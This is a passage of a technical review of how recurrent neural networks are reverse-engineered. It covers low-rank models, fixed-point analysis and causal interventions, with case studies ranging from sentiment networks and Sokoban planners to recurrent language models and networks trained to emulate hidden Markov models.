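Near zero, the steep units cancel most of the shallow units' positive feedback, so 0 is stable. Further out, the steep units reach their limit while the shallow units' contribution is still growing. This creates two more stable points at about ±2.46. Unstable points at about ±0.19 separate the three memories.

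The two classes of neuron now support different memories. Removing the steep units makes 0 unstable and leaves only the outer memories, at about ±2.98. Removing the shallow units leaves only the memory at 0. An experimenter looking for neurons that are active during the memory at 0 would find none, because every unit's output is 0 there. The steep units sustain that memory by the way they respond when the state deviates from it.

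An input can have much the same effect as silencing a population. If it drives the population onto the flat part of tanh, the units still fire but hardly respond to changes in κ, so they contribute little to the feedback. A unit's gain is the slope of φ at its current activation. A context signal that lowers the gain of one population can change the flow without changing the weights.

Beiran and colleagues also prove that, with enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region. The rank therefore limits the number of dimensions, and the population structure shapes the flow within them. The proof does not show how to calculate the number of populations a particular flow needs.

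### Finding every fixed point

Low rank removes the risk of missing fixed points if the units have a piecewise-linear response, such as the ReLU, whose output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The network is linear for any given pattern of off units (below the threshold) and on units (above it), so solving a single system of equations gives the candidate fixed point for that pattern. The analyst then checks that the solution has the assumed pattern.

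A network of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on/off patterns, too many to check one by one. But without input, the fixed points of a rank-two network all lie on a plane, and each unit switches on or off across one line in that plane. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so solving at most 5,051 pairs of equations finds every fixed point. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* proves more generally that, for N units and a fixed rank R, the number of systems of equations grows no faster than Nᴿ. This is the exact method from the earlier comparison, which used a rank-two network that stored an angle on an approximate ring.

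With 100 units and rank five, the bound is already about 79 million systems. The approximate method can be faster on some networks, but it failed to converge on others in the time allowed. The guarantee also doesn't apply to tanh units or to trained networks whose weights are not low-rank. Researchers can fit a low-rank model to such a network and find all of the model's fixed points, but how informative these are about the original network depends on how good the fit is.

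The rank of a reduced model can also depend on how the model treats noise. For one minute of electrical recordings from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp, an earlier method without noise in its dynamics used 16 dimensions. The noisy low-rank networks in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* matched its accuracy with three. In these networks, noise acts only within the few dimensions of the recurrent dynamics. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but may not be true of a brain.

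### Fitting a low-rank stand-in

A reduced model can produce the right output by a different mechanism. One check is to compare it with the original network on inputs not used for fitting. A stricter check is to compare their internal trajectories, unit by unit where possible. The uniform and split networks would pass both checks when compared with each other, yet they respond differently to damage. The most informative check is therefore to use the reduced model to predict the effect of an intervention, then carry out that intervention on the original network.

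Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, applied all three checks to their method, LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories). LINT runs a low-rank network on the same inputs as the original network and adjusts its m, n and input vectors until each unit's output follows that of the matching unit in the original. LINT does not train the low-rank network on the task itself.

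They first tested original networks for which they already knew the answer, which were low-rank networks of 512 units trained on four tasks. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect match on new trials. "Effective weights" leave out the parts of n that overlap with neither m nor the input vectors, because in theory those parts do not affect the dynamics.

| Task | Rank | Match of trajectories (R²) | Correlation of all weights | Correlation of effective weights |
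|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the sign of a noisy signal | 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Compare two values across a delay | 2 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Decide the sign of one of two signals, depending on context | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Report whether two stimuli match | 2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

LINT fits the trajectories most closely on the matching task but recovers the weights least accurately there, so a close fit to activity does not guarantee that it has recovered the wiring. Even a perfect correlation of effective weights would leave some doubt, because the uniform and split networks have identical effective weights but can respond differently when the same units are silenced.

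Valente and colleagues also studied networks trained without a rank limit. A rank-one network was enough to replace the original on the context task, and a rank-two network on the matching task. Both replacements performed their task when connected to the original network's output weights. Keeping only the largest components of the original matrix worked much less well, and the context task needed four or five of them. These two tasks suit low-dimensional solutions. On a harder task, reporting the K-th last stimulus in a series, the rank that LINT needed increased linearly with K.

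In the context task, the network receives signals A and B and a cue indicating which one to use. A reduced model revealed a mechanism for ignoring the other signal. Grouping the model's units by their weights identified two populations with strong connections from the cues. One carries signal B into the recurrent loop that accumulates evidence. In context A, the cue pushes these units onto the flat part of tanh, which lowers their gain and keeps signal B out of the loop. The other population carries signal A and is suppressed in the same way in context B.

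If this account is right, silencing the population that carries signal B should ruin performance in context B and spare it in context A, and silencing the other population should do the reverse. Each unit in the stand-in corresponds to one in the original, so Valente and colleagues could test this by silencing the same units in the original. Each time, the original failed in the predicted context but not in the other, so general damage can't explain the result. The stand-in had also led them to populations that were not apparent in the original's own input weights.

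This is good evidence that the original network uses the same division of labour, at least in the network tested. It does not show that the reduced model's individual weights match the original's, because silencing hundreds of units at once tests only their combined effect.

Valente and colleagues also fitted recordings from two monkeys performing a similar task, with 727 neurons from one and 574 from the other. On eight held-out task conditions of the 72, rank-one networks achieved an R² of 0.66 and 0.57 for the two monkeys, respectively. In the fitted networks, 570 and 389 of the neurons had small weights, and silencing them barely affected performance. The recordings alone can't confirm that the same is true in the monkeys. The fits also assumed that the recorded area generates the choice itself. Recordings may not be enough to test this assumption, given the ambiguity between recurrent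 dynamics and inputs that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found.

### Cutting down the original weights

One can also remove parts of a trained network's weights, rather than fit new ones, and test how well the network still performs. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units on a context task and 20 to produce sine waves. They counted a reduced network as performing like the original if its error was at most four times the original's.

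Selecting the largest components of the weight matrix again kept more components than necessary. One network needed 88 of its 100 components for the context task, and another needed 86 for the sine waves. Adding a component could also worsen performance. With 60 components, one network made both choices correctly, but with 61 it went to the wrong endpoint on every trial of one type. The extra component changed the flow only slightly, but in a region that the state crosses early in the trial, and nothing later brought the state back.

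Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the flow. At a given state, they remove a direction a (a vector of length 1) from the output of the recurrent matrix W:

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Krause and colleagues measure how far removing a direction from W moves the network's next state, and pick the direction that moves it most. They repeat this at many states along the network's average trajectories and combine the results into a ranked list of *operative dimensions*. The first 15 were enough for the context task, and the first 29 for sine waves. A second version of the method, which removes directions from the activity patterns to which W responds, needed 27 and 41. As dimensions were added, the network's internal trajectories, as well as its output, approached those of the full network.

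The definition helps explain why so few dimensions are enough. If r is the vector of the units' outputs, removing the direction a changes the next state by an amount proportional to |a · Wr|. This is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that moment. So the output version of the method finds the main directions of recurrent input along the network's usual paths. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in these networks' activity, so it's not surprising that a modest number of weight dimensions can sustain it. Krause and colleagues note that the two numbers are closely linked.

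The dimensions derived from one context alone worked poorly in the other, while those derived from trials ending in one choice worked fairly well on trials ending in the other. This suggests that the network uses largely separate parts of its weight matrix to select each signal but reuses the same parts to accumulate evidence in either direction.

The reduced matrix is part of the original one, so it is less likely to work by an unrelated mechanism. But it is only guaranteed to preserve the flow at the sampled states, and dimensions taken from random states performed much worse. The reduced network also still needs explaining, because with 100 units and 15 weight dimensions it is smaller than the original but still too complex for a person to follow.

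LINT needed only one dimension for a similar task, but the networks and the standards of success differed. The two methods also address different questions, so neither number is the single correct dimensionality of the mechanism. LINT fits new weights to find the simplest ones that could produce the activity, whereas Krause and colleagues ask how much of the existing weights the network needs.

### Models without the original neurons

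Other reductions describe the flow with as few variables as possible, without matching those variables to the original network's units. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed point and its slowest directions. The linearisation there predicts that nearby states collapse onto a line or plane. In the nonlinear network, that line or plane continues outwards as a curved surface called a spectral submanifold, and a state on this surface stays on it. An algorithm fits one set of polynomials to the shape of the surface and another to the movement along it. Unlike a linearisation, such a model can contain several fixed points or a cycle.

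A 100-unit network for the context task was reduced to a polynomial in one variable. With a constant signal, the reduced model has a stable fixed point for each of the two choices and an unstable fixed point between them. All three fixed points also exist in the full network, and the reduced model reproduced the full network's trajectories with an average error of about 0.03.

The result changes the usual account of this network, in which inputs push the state along a line attractor. According to Marraffa and colleagues, the choice depends on where the unstable point lies. The signal moves that point along the curve so that the starting state ends up on the side that leads to the correct choice. For one weak signal, the direct push along the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but a state that starts on the correct side still reaches the right one. One could test this on the full network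 by starting it just to either side of the predicted boundary.

The reduced model of a 100-unit network that produces sine waves has two variables and a stable cycle. The cycle's frequency was 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network, but the average trajectory error was about 0.5, much higher than for the context task. The frequency difference may account for part of this error, because two waves that differ by 0.01 Hz drift half a cycle apart in 50 seconds. The cycle explains how the network oscillates, even if the model can't predict the network's state far ahead.

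The third example was a 256-unit network that stores an angle. Its apparent ring attractor turned out to be a loop with one stable and one unstable point, joined by two slow paths. Given enough time, almost every stored angle would drift to the stable point. Marraffa and colleagues suggest that loops of this kind are common to all RNNs trained on short-term memory, but one network is weak evidence for that, and the networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained were more varied.

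The method needs at least one fixed point whose position is roughly known. Its polynomials support claims about the flow and predictions about pushing the state or changing the input. They have no terms for individual connections, so they can't support claims about the wiring or predict what silencing a particular neuron would do.

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. In *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) used it to reduce a trained network to two units. A flat plot can show the entire flow of two units, but neither unit corresponds to a neuron in the large network. To test the small network's mechanism in the large one, an experimenter has to find the population pattern that matches each unit and push the large network's state along it. Without such a test, the two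 units may summarise the behaviour well without showing how the large network produces it.

Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel proposed latent circuit inference in a 2022 preprint and published it in 2025. The method fits a small circuit to the mixed responses of many neurons. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, explain how such a circuit could relate to the real wiring. Each connection in the small circuit would represent an interaction between activity patterns that low-rank weights implement in the full network. If so, weakening the corresponding low-rank part of the full network's weights should have the same effect as weakening the connection in the small circuit.

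That test matters because a circuit inferred from activity alone can be wrong. Langdon and colleagues give the example of cells that track the direction an animal's head is pointing. Models can produce almost the same ring of activity through excitation between neighbouring cells or through structured inhibition between these cells and others that respond to turning. A small circuit fitted to that activity might contain either mechanism.

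Another approach is to make the network interpretable before training it. *Discovering Novel Circuit Mechanisms in Higher Cognition through Factor-Centric Recurrent Neural Network* (2026) introduces Restricted-RNN, which describes a circuit in terms of factors (the few variables that a population carries) and the groups of neurons through which those factors influence each other. The preprint proposes mechanisms for controlling a remembered sequence and for a puzzling reversal of firing rates during decisions, and reports that recordings from monkey frontal and parietal cortex support key predictions of both. The recordings are evidence about whether the brain works that way, but they reveal little about an ordinary RNN trained on the same task. That network need not be organised around factors, so it would have to be tested with its own interventions.

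## Evidence from interventions

The uniform and split networks of the last section produce the same activity, and we can tell them apart only by silencing some of their units. Observation often leaves similar doubt about what a unit does. If a unit is always more active before a network answers "left", it may cause the answer or only respond to the input that causes it. The developing decision may also feed back to the unit, as is common in recurrent networks. An intervention sets the unit to a value it would not otherwise have had and lets the rest of the network respond. Any difference from an undisturbed run on the same input is then an effect of the change.

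### What each intervention tests

In the table, h is the hidden state, hᵢ is the activity of unit i, and u and v are directions (vectors of length 1).

| Intervention | Change made | What it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing | Set hᵢ to 0 | Whether the behaviour needs the unit | Silence equally many other units that are about as active |
| Mean replacement | Set hᵢ to its average over trials | Whether the behaviour needs the unit's variation between trials | Do the same to other units that vary as much |
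| Patching | Set hᵢ to its value in another trial | Whether that activity is enough to transfer the other trial's behaviour | Patch from a trial with the same answer |
| Removing a direction | Replace h by h − u(u · h) | Whether the behaviour needs the signal along u | Remove other directions along which the state varies as much |
| Pushing the state | Replace h by h + αv | Whether a signal along v is enough to produce the behaviour | Push equally far in other directions |
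| Editing weights | Delete or rescale connections | Whether the behaviour needs them, or whether strengthening them has the predicted effect | Make an equally large edit elsewhere |

Silencing a unit sets its output to zero, which is not always a neutral value. The output of a softplus unit is always positive, so setting it to zero also removes a constant drive that other units may depend on. Replacing the output with its mean preserves that drive. The mean should come from the same time step of other trials, because a single average over the whole trial would also flatten the unit's normal time course. Even then, the unit may never take that value. For example, the one-bit memory from the opening section rests at −0.96 or +0.96. If both are equally common, the mean is 0, the unstable point between the two memories.

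Patching comes from work on language models. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one internal activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the shift in this context. Patching in the opposite direction, from a run that fails into one that succeeds, tests whether the activation is necessary.

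A common way to measure the result is a patch score:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each word stands for a measure of the output in one run, such as the model's preference for the right answer. "Clean" is the run that succeeds, "corrupted" is the run that fails, and "patched" is the failing run with the replacement. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the score can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and warns that a patch may carry over correlated variables along with the intended one.

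Replacing an RNN's whole hidden state with the state from another trial succeeds by definition, because the rest of the trial will follow that other trial exactly if the remaining inputs are the same. A patch can provide evidence about the mechanism only if it replaces just part of the state.

Interventions need controls because any large enough disturbance can ruin a network's performance. The controls in the table test whether an equally large disturbance elsewhere has the same effect. It also helps to measure a behaviour that the intervention should leave intact, as Valente and colleagues did when they silenced units that mattered in only one of two contexts.

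### What recurrence changes

A recurrent network carries the effect of an intervention into later time steps. A wrong answer at step 10 does not show when the computation went wrong, because a change at step 3 may have persisted until then. Other units also respond to the change, and some can take over the function that the intervention removed.

Two units that remember whether a cue appeared can show both problems. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and both start off. The cue x is 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. The rules are:

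A(t+1) = 1 if A(t) + x(t) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

B(t+1) = 1 if B(t) + x(t) − A(t) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The network outputs "cue" at step 10 if either unit is on. In a normal run, the cue turns on both units, A and B, at step 2. Unit A then switches B off at step 3 and holds the memory alone.

If we silence A at every step, nothing switches B off, so B holds the memory and the answer is correct. If we silence A only during steps 4 to 6, B is already off, so the memory is lost and the answer is wrong. A seems unnecessary in the first test and necessary in the second because the first tests whether the network can do the task without A, while the second tests whether a normal run depends on A during those steps. Silencing A at step 2 alone does no harm, so the dependence begins at step 3. Silencing B alone also does no harm, and only silencing both units throughout reveals that B is a backup.

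*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, builds a method on this kind of timed test. It silences units within limited windows and combines the results with Jacobians computed along the network's path. A small deviation δ at step t becomes, k steps later,

δ(t+k) ≈ J(t+k−1) … J(t+1) J(t) δ(t)

The entry in row i and column j of this product estimates how much a small change in unit j at step t alters unit i at step t+k. The product shows how units influence each other in each period of the trial, whereas the weight matrix is the same throughout.

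Silencing complements the Jacobians because it makes large changes. In the one-bit memory, the Jacobian at −0.96 is about 0.17, so a small deviation almost disappears within a few steps. But a disturbance that pushes the state past 0 flips the memory permanently, which cannot be predicted from that Jacobian alone.

On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the working circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting units by correlation. The workshop paper also applies it to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's recordings from mice doing a visual task. In these networks, the method identified a role for VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, in responding to unexpected stimuli. It also found contributions that occurred only at certain times, which static analyses missed. The artificial tasks are the stronger test because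 the other networks have no known circuit to compare with the result.

### States the network never visits

An intervention can create a state that never occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates will produce such a state, given enough patches, unless the set of normal states is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three popular methods used on large networks, and all three produced states outside the normal range.

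A ring attractor illustrates the problem. Suppose a network stores an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1. Its state is (1, 0) in one trial, representing 0°, and (0, 1) in another, representing 90°. Combining the first coordinate from the 0° trial with the second from the 90° trial gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre. If the state then moves straight back to the ring, it will settle at 45°, an angle from neither trial. The opposite combination gives (0, 0), which represents no angle.

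Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later computation, and pernicious if it activates normally unused pathways, because the behaviour can then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Their analysis isn't specific to recurrent networks. Harmlessness is harder to establish in these networks because the change must have no effect at any later step. In the earlier example, unit 1 accumulates the value of unit 2, and the output reads only unit 1. Pushing unit 2 has no immediate effect on the output but shifts it later.

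### Removing context from a sentiment network

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo began with an invented language to find out how sentiment networks handle phrases like "not bad". Its ordinary words have values from −2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reverses the sign of the next four words.

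In a GRU trained on this language, each modifier pushed the state off the line attractor, and the state stayed off for as long as the modifier applied. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed individual modes of the linearised dynamics from the state. Removing one fast-decaying mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing a pair of oscillating modes eliminated the effect of "not".

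A modifier is a word that changes the network's response to the words that follow. Modifiers are not labeled in real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian of a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Words like "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" caused large changes. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the modifiers pushed the state, and the deflections along them faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. The usual plot of the two main components does not show these directions.

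They then ran the network while removing three modifier directions from its state at every step. The network now treated "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much the same, but it still added up positive and negative words. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by about four percentage points, roughly as much as when the words of each review were put in random order. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

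Removing a direction from the network's state at every step can also erase much of the total stored along the line attractor, even when the two are nearly perpendicular. If the cosine between them is 0.1, each removal takes away 1% of the stored total, and only 17% is left after the 175 words of an average review. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo avoided this by making the modifier directions exactly perpendicular to the line.

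Removing three random directions is a weak control because, in a network of 256 units, they contain on average only about 1% of a state's squared length, so removing them barely disturbs the network. Removing three other directions with as much activity as the targeted ones would be a stricter test. But the selective effect on context is hard to explain as general damage.

Smaller effects appeared at the beginning and end of reviews. The network's initial state lay in the modifier directions and acted like "extremely" on the opening words. Removing those directions from the initial state alone lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end also had more influence because their temporary effects had no time to fade. Adding 50 blank words to each review let those effects fade and reduced the number of correctly classified reviews by another 20.

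The removals test necessity. For evidence of sufficiency, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added decaying modifier effects to a bag-of-words classifier. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU, so the mechanism can account for about 90% of the GRU's advantage. On IMDB, however, the extended classifier was more accurate than the GRU (90.75% compared with 89.63%), so the two models may work differently.

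### Lesions in a network with fifteen tasks

Silencing units is more informative when a network performs several tasks, because each task can serve as a control for the others. Yang and colleagues found that silencing a group of units in such a network impaired tasks that shared a computation but not the others. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined the network's fixed points to explain this result.

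Researchers trained networks on 15 tasks, with a constant input specifying which task to perform. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it and then responds in that direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. A *dynamical motif* is a pattern of flow around a set of fixed points that carries out one part of a task, such as a ring attractor that stores the direction.

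Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by gradually changing the task input from one task's to the other's and tracking the fixed points. The ring attractor for memory persisted throughout, so both tasks use the same one. A sudden jump in the fixed points is weaker evidence that the motifs differ, because a different path between the same two inputs might avoid it. The intermediate inputs never occurred in training, so this test also takes the network outside its normal conditions.

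Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by how much their activity varied in each period of each task. They then silenced one or two groups at a time for whole trials in a 128-unit network and described six examples. One group mattered for delayed responses. With it silenced, the network still moved to roughly the normal fixed points while the stimulus was present, but the ring attractor failed to rotate into the directions that drive the output when it was time to respond. Silencing a group associated with "anti" stimuli harmed the anti tasks but left the fixed points of the ordinary memory task almost unchanged.

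These lesions connect behaviour to dynamics, because the same group of units is necessary for a behaviour and for the flow that produces it. The boundaries between groups are less certain. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off was arbitrary, and they combined neighbouring groups for two of the six lesions. The method also depends on the type of unit. In networks of tanh units, whose activity can be negative, the motifs did not correspond to separate groups of units. For these networks, removing directions in activity space would be a better test than silencing units.

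They also tested whether existing motifs were enough for a new task. They trained networks on two tasks that together contained the anti and memory motifs, then froze all the weights. For the new task, which needed both motifs, they trained only its input vector. These networks learned about as quickly and as well as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without the anti motif learned more slowly and less reliably, but they could still create it through the new input vector, without any change to their recurrent weights.

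### Plans in Sokoban players

Much larger networks than these play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. One of them, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. Each channel holds one number per square of the board, so the cell state has 6,144 numbers on an 8 × 8 board. The network updates its state three times before every move. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found activity in the DRC that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead and influenced them.

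Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a plan by changing the network's hidden state. They trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict, from the activity at each square, which way the player would enter that square and which way a box would leave it. Each prediction, such as "right" or "never", has its own vector. Adding that vector to the activity at a square should write the corresponding instruction into the plan.

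Bush and colleagues used test levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar length as the control.

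| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Trained | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

At layer 3, random vectors succeeded in changing the player's route in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points over five sets of vectors. At least one set must therefore have succeeded in over two thirds of the levels. A change in the player's route is weak evidence by itself, since some random vectors produce it too. A change in the box's route at layer 3 is much stronger evidence, because random vectors almost never produced one. There were 200 levels of each kind, but they were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

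In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler form of the plan in a DRC trained on 10 × 10 boards. Many individual channels each stand for a direction, and high activity at a square means a box or the player will move that way from there. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store the plan.

The researchers tested the labels by erasing the value that a channel carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the latest observation. This removes stored information but keeps the channel's activity closer to normal than silencing it would. Erasing the path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by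 41.3%.

This test shows where the network stores information that it needs later. Other channels can be crucial to behaviour even if the test shows little effect, because the network can recompute their values at every step. Some of them represent the next move, and changing their activity made the network take a different move in about 99% of attempts.

The same kind of test distinguished what causes the network's behavior from what only predicts it. Changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% when using probes. For the player's own movements, changing the channels worked in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

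Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the weights. In a DRC, a kernel is a small grid of weights that connects one channel to another and applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Others make competing directions suppress each other, so in a level with two equally good routes, the one with stronger activation normally eliminates the other. When the researchers deleted the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active.

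Strengthening the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level that it had not solved without the change. This is stronger evidence than another deletion would be, because the account predicted an improvement and arbitrary damage rarely produces one. The explanation is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks with the same design.

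### Recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are language models that carry a compressed state from one word to the next, so they are also recurrent networks, but on a far larger scale. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* found that most of the methods it tested from transformers, the standard design for language models, also work on these models. One method steers the output by adding a vector to the model's internal activity, much as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

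*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also used patching, restoring individual states in corrupted runs for 400 facts, such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. No type of state was specialised for the early position where recall was expected, so patching did not identify which parameters retrieve the fact. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tested groups of activations in Mamba by patching and zeroing them. Its best groups scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The paper concludes that several circuits cooperate. A low sufficiency score could also arise if the patched activations conflict with the rest of the state, which still comes from the other input.

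Other language models, such as the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, are recurrent in depth, applying the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) ran Huginn for up to 32 repetitions and found that the keys and values in its attention layers approach a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that different words converge after different numbers of repetitions, with little relation to their position in the text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines the states of each layer within the repeated block.

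These findings extend fixed-point analysis to models large enough to be useful, but they are observational. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's internal states to look for hidden reasoning steps, found little evidence of them, and left patching to future work. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) patches individual reasoning steps in models that reason internally, including one with only three layers.

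A model's state may stop changing only after the answer is settled, so convergence does not show that the model depends on its fixed points. One could test this dependence in Huginn by pushing a word's state away from its fixed point, before and after it converges, and comparing the effects on the answer. A push of equal size in a random direction would be the control.

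## One mechanism followed from population flow to single neurons

Most of the studies so far present evidence at one or two levels of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Elia Torre, Michele Viscione and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) traces one mechanism through all five levels, from a network's outputs down to six of its neurons, so readers can examine the links between levels. An account of the neurons explains the flow only if changing those neurons changes the flow in the predicted way.

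### Training a network to switch at random

The networks in earlier sections received informative inputs, such as pulses, words or the layout of a puzzle. Torre and colleagues wanted networks that change their behaviour spontaneously, as animals do. Neuroscientists often describe such behaviour with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is always in one of a few states that an observer can't see. At every step it emits a visible output, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities.

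The simplest HMM in the study has two states and three outputs. One state emits output 1 in 99% of steps, the other emits output 3 in 99% of steps, and both emit output 2 in the remaining 1%. At each step the model switches state with probability 0.05, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. HMMs make good test cases because the true process is known exactly. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* uses them for the same reason, though its networks infer the hidden state from a sequence instead of generating sequences.

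An RNN's update rule is deterministic, so the randomness has to come from outside. At each step, the networks received between 1 and 200 independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The update rule was

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + W_in x(t))

where W holds the recurrent weights, W_in the input weights and x(t) the noise. The networks had 50, 150 or 200 units. A weighted sum of their activity gave each of the three outputs a score, called a logit, and a random draw favoured outputs with higher logits. This draw does not feed back into h, so only the input noise can make the hidden state switch.

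Training also needs an error measure that doesn't count a network as wrong just because it switches at step 34 when a sample from the HMM switches at step 31. Torre and colleagues therefore used the Sinkhorn divergence, which compares a whole batch of generated sequences with a whole batch from the HMM. It softly pairs sequences across the two batches to make the pairs as similar as possible, and the remaining difference is the error. For the two-state model, the training set contained 30,000 sequences of 100 steps.

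The targets came from three families: chains of two to five states in which only neighbours are connected, a three-state model in which every state can lead to every other, and a ring of four states. Torre and colleagues compared networks and targets on four measures:

- the distance between whole sequences after pairing
- how often each output follows each other output
- the overall frequency of each output
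- how often the output changes

They report a good match on all four. More noise inputs improved it, while going beyond 150 units made little difference.

This match is weak evidence about the mechanism, because every measure except the distance between sequences depends only on single outputs or consecutive pairs. For example, a clock could switch between outputs 1 and 3 exactly every 20 steps, while a single linear unit, h(t+1) = 0.988h(t) + x(t), could emit output 1 when h is positive and output 3 when it is negative. Both would change their output in about 5% of steps and use the two outputs equally often, so apart from the rare output 2 they would match the HMM on those measures. The distance between whole sequences could distinguish them from the HMM, and the training loss does penalise bad timing, but evidence for a particular mechanism has to come from inside the network.

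### Orbits that need noise

Without input, the state of every network examined went to a single fixed point from any random start. With noise as input, the state moved in one direction around a closed orbit. In the two-state case, it moves slowly through two regions of the orbit, each with a different dominant output, and quickly between them. This flow explains how a network with a single fixed point can alternate between two outputs, which the output statistics alone could not explain.

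The noise has a mean of zero, yet it keeps the state away from the fixed point. This can happen because a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and passes positive ones. If a single ReLU unit is at rest and receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.40. In the full network, recurrent dynamics pull the state back against this outward push.

Torre and colleagues contrast the single fixed point with the landscape one might expect, which has a separate attractor for each hidden state. Their published equation cannot produce that landscape, because it has no bias term (a constant added to each unit's input) and ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c. If some nonzero state h* were fixed without input, every positive multiple of h* would be fixed too, so isolated attractors away from zero are impossible. Zero itself is a fixed point whatever the weights. Training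 did determine that other states return to zero instead of growing. A fairer test of whether training tends to produce orbits rather than separate attractors would use networks with biases, or with tanh units like those in the three-bit memory.

The same property determines how the orbit grows. Doubling all the noise values doubles every state on the trajectory, so the radius should be proportional to the noise's standard deviation. Torre and colleagues report that it grows linearly with the variance, which they set to 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. As the variance rises from 1 to 4, the equation implies that the radius doubles, whereas proportionality to the variance would quadruple it. A square-root curve looks fairly straight over that range, so it may have been mistaken for a line in the plots. The code, which is public, may also include biases that the equation omits.

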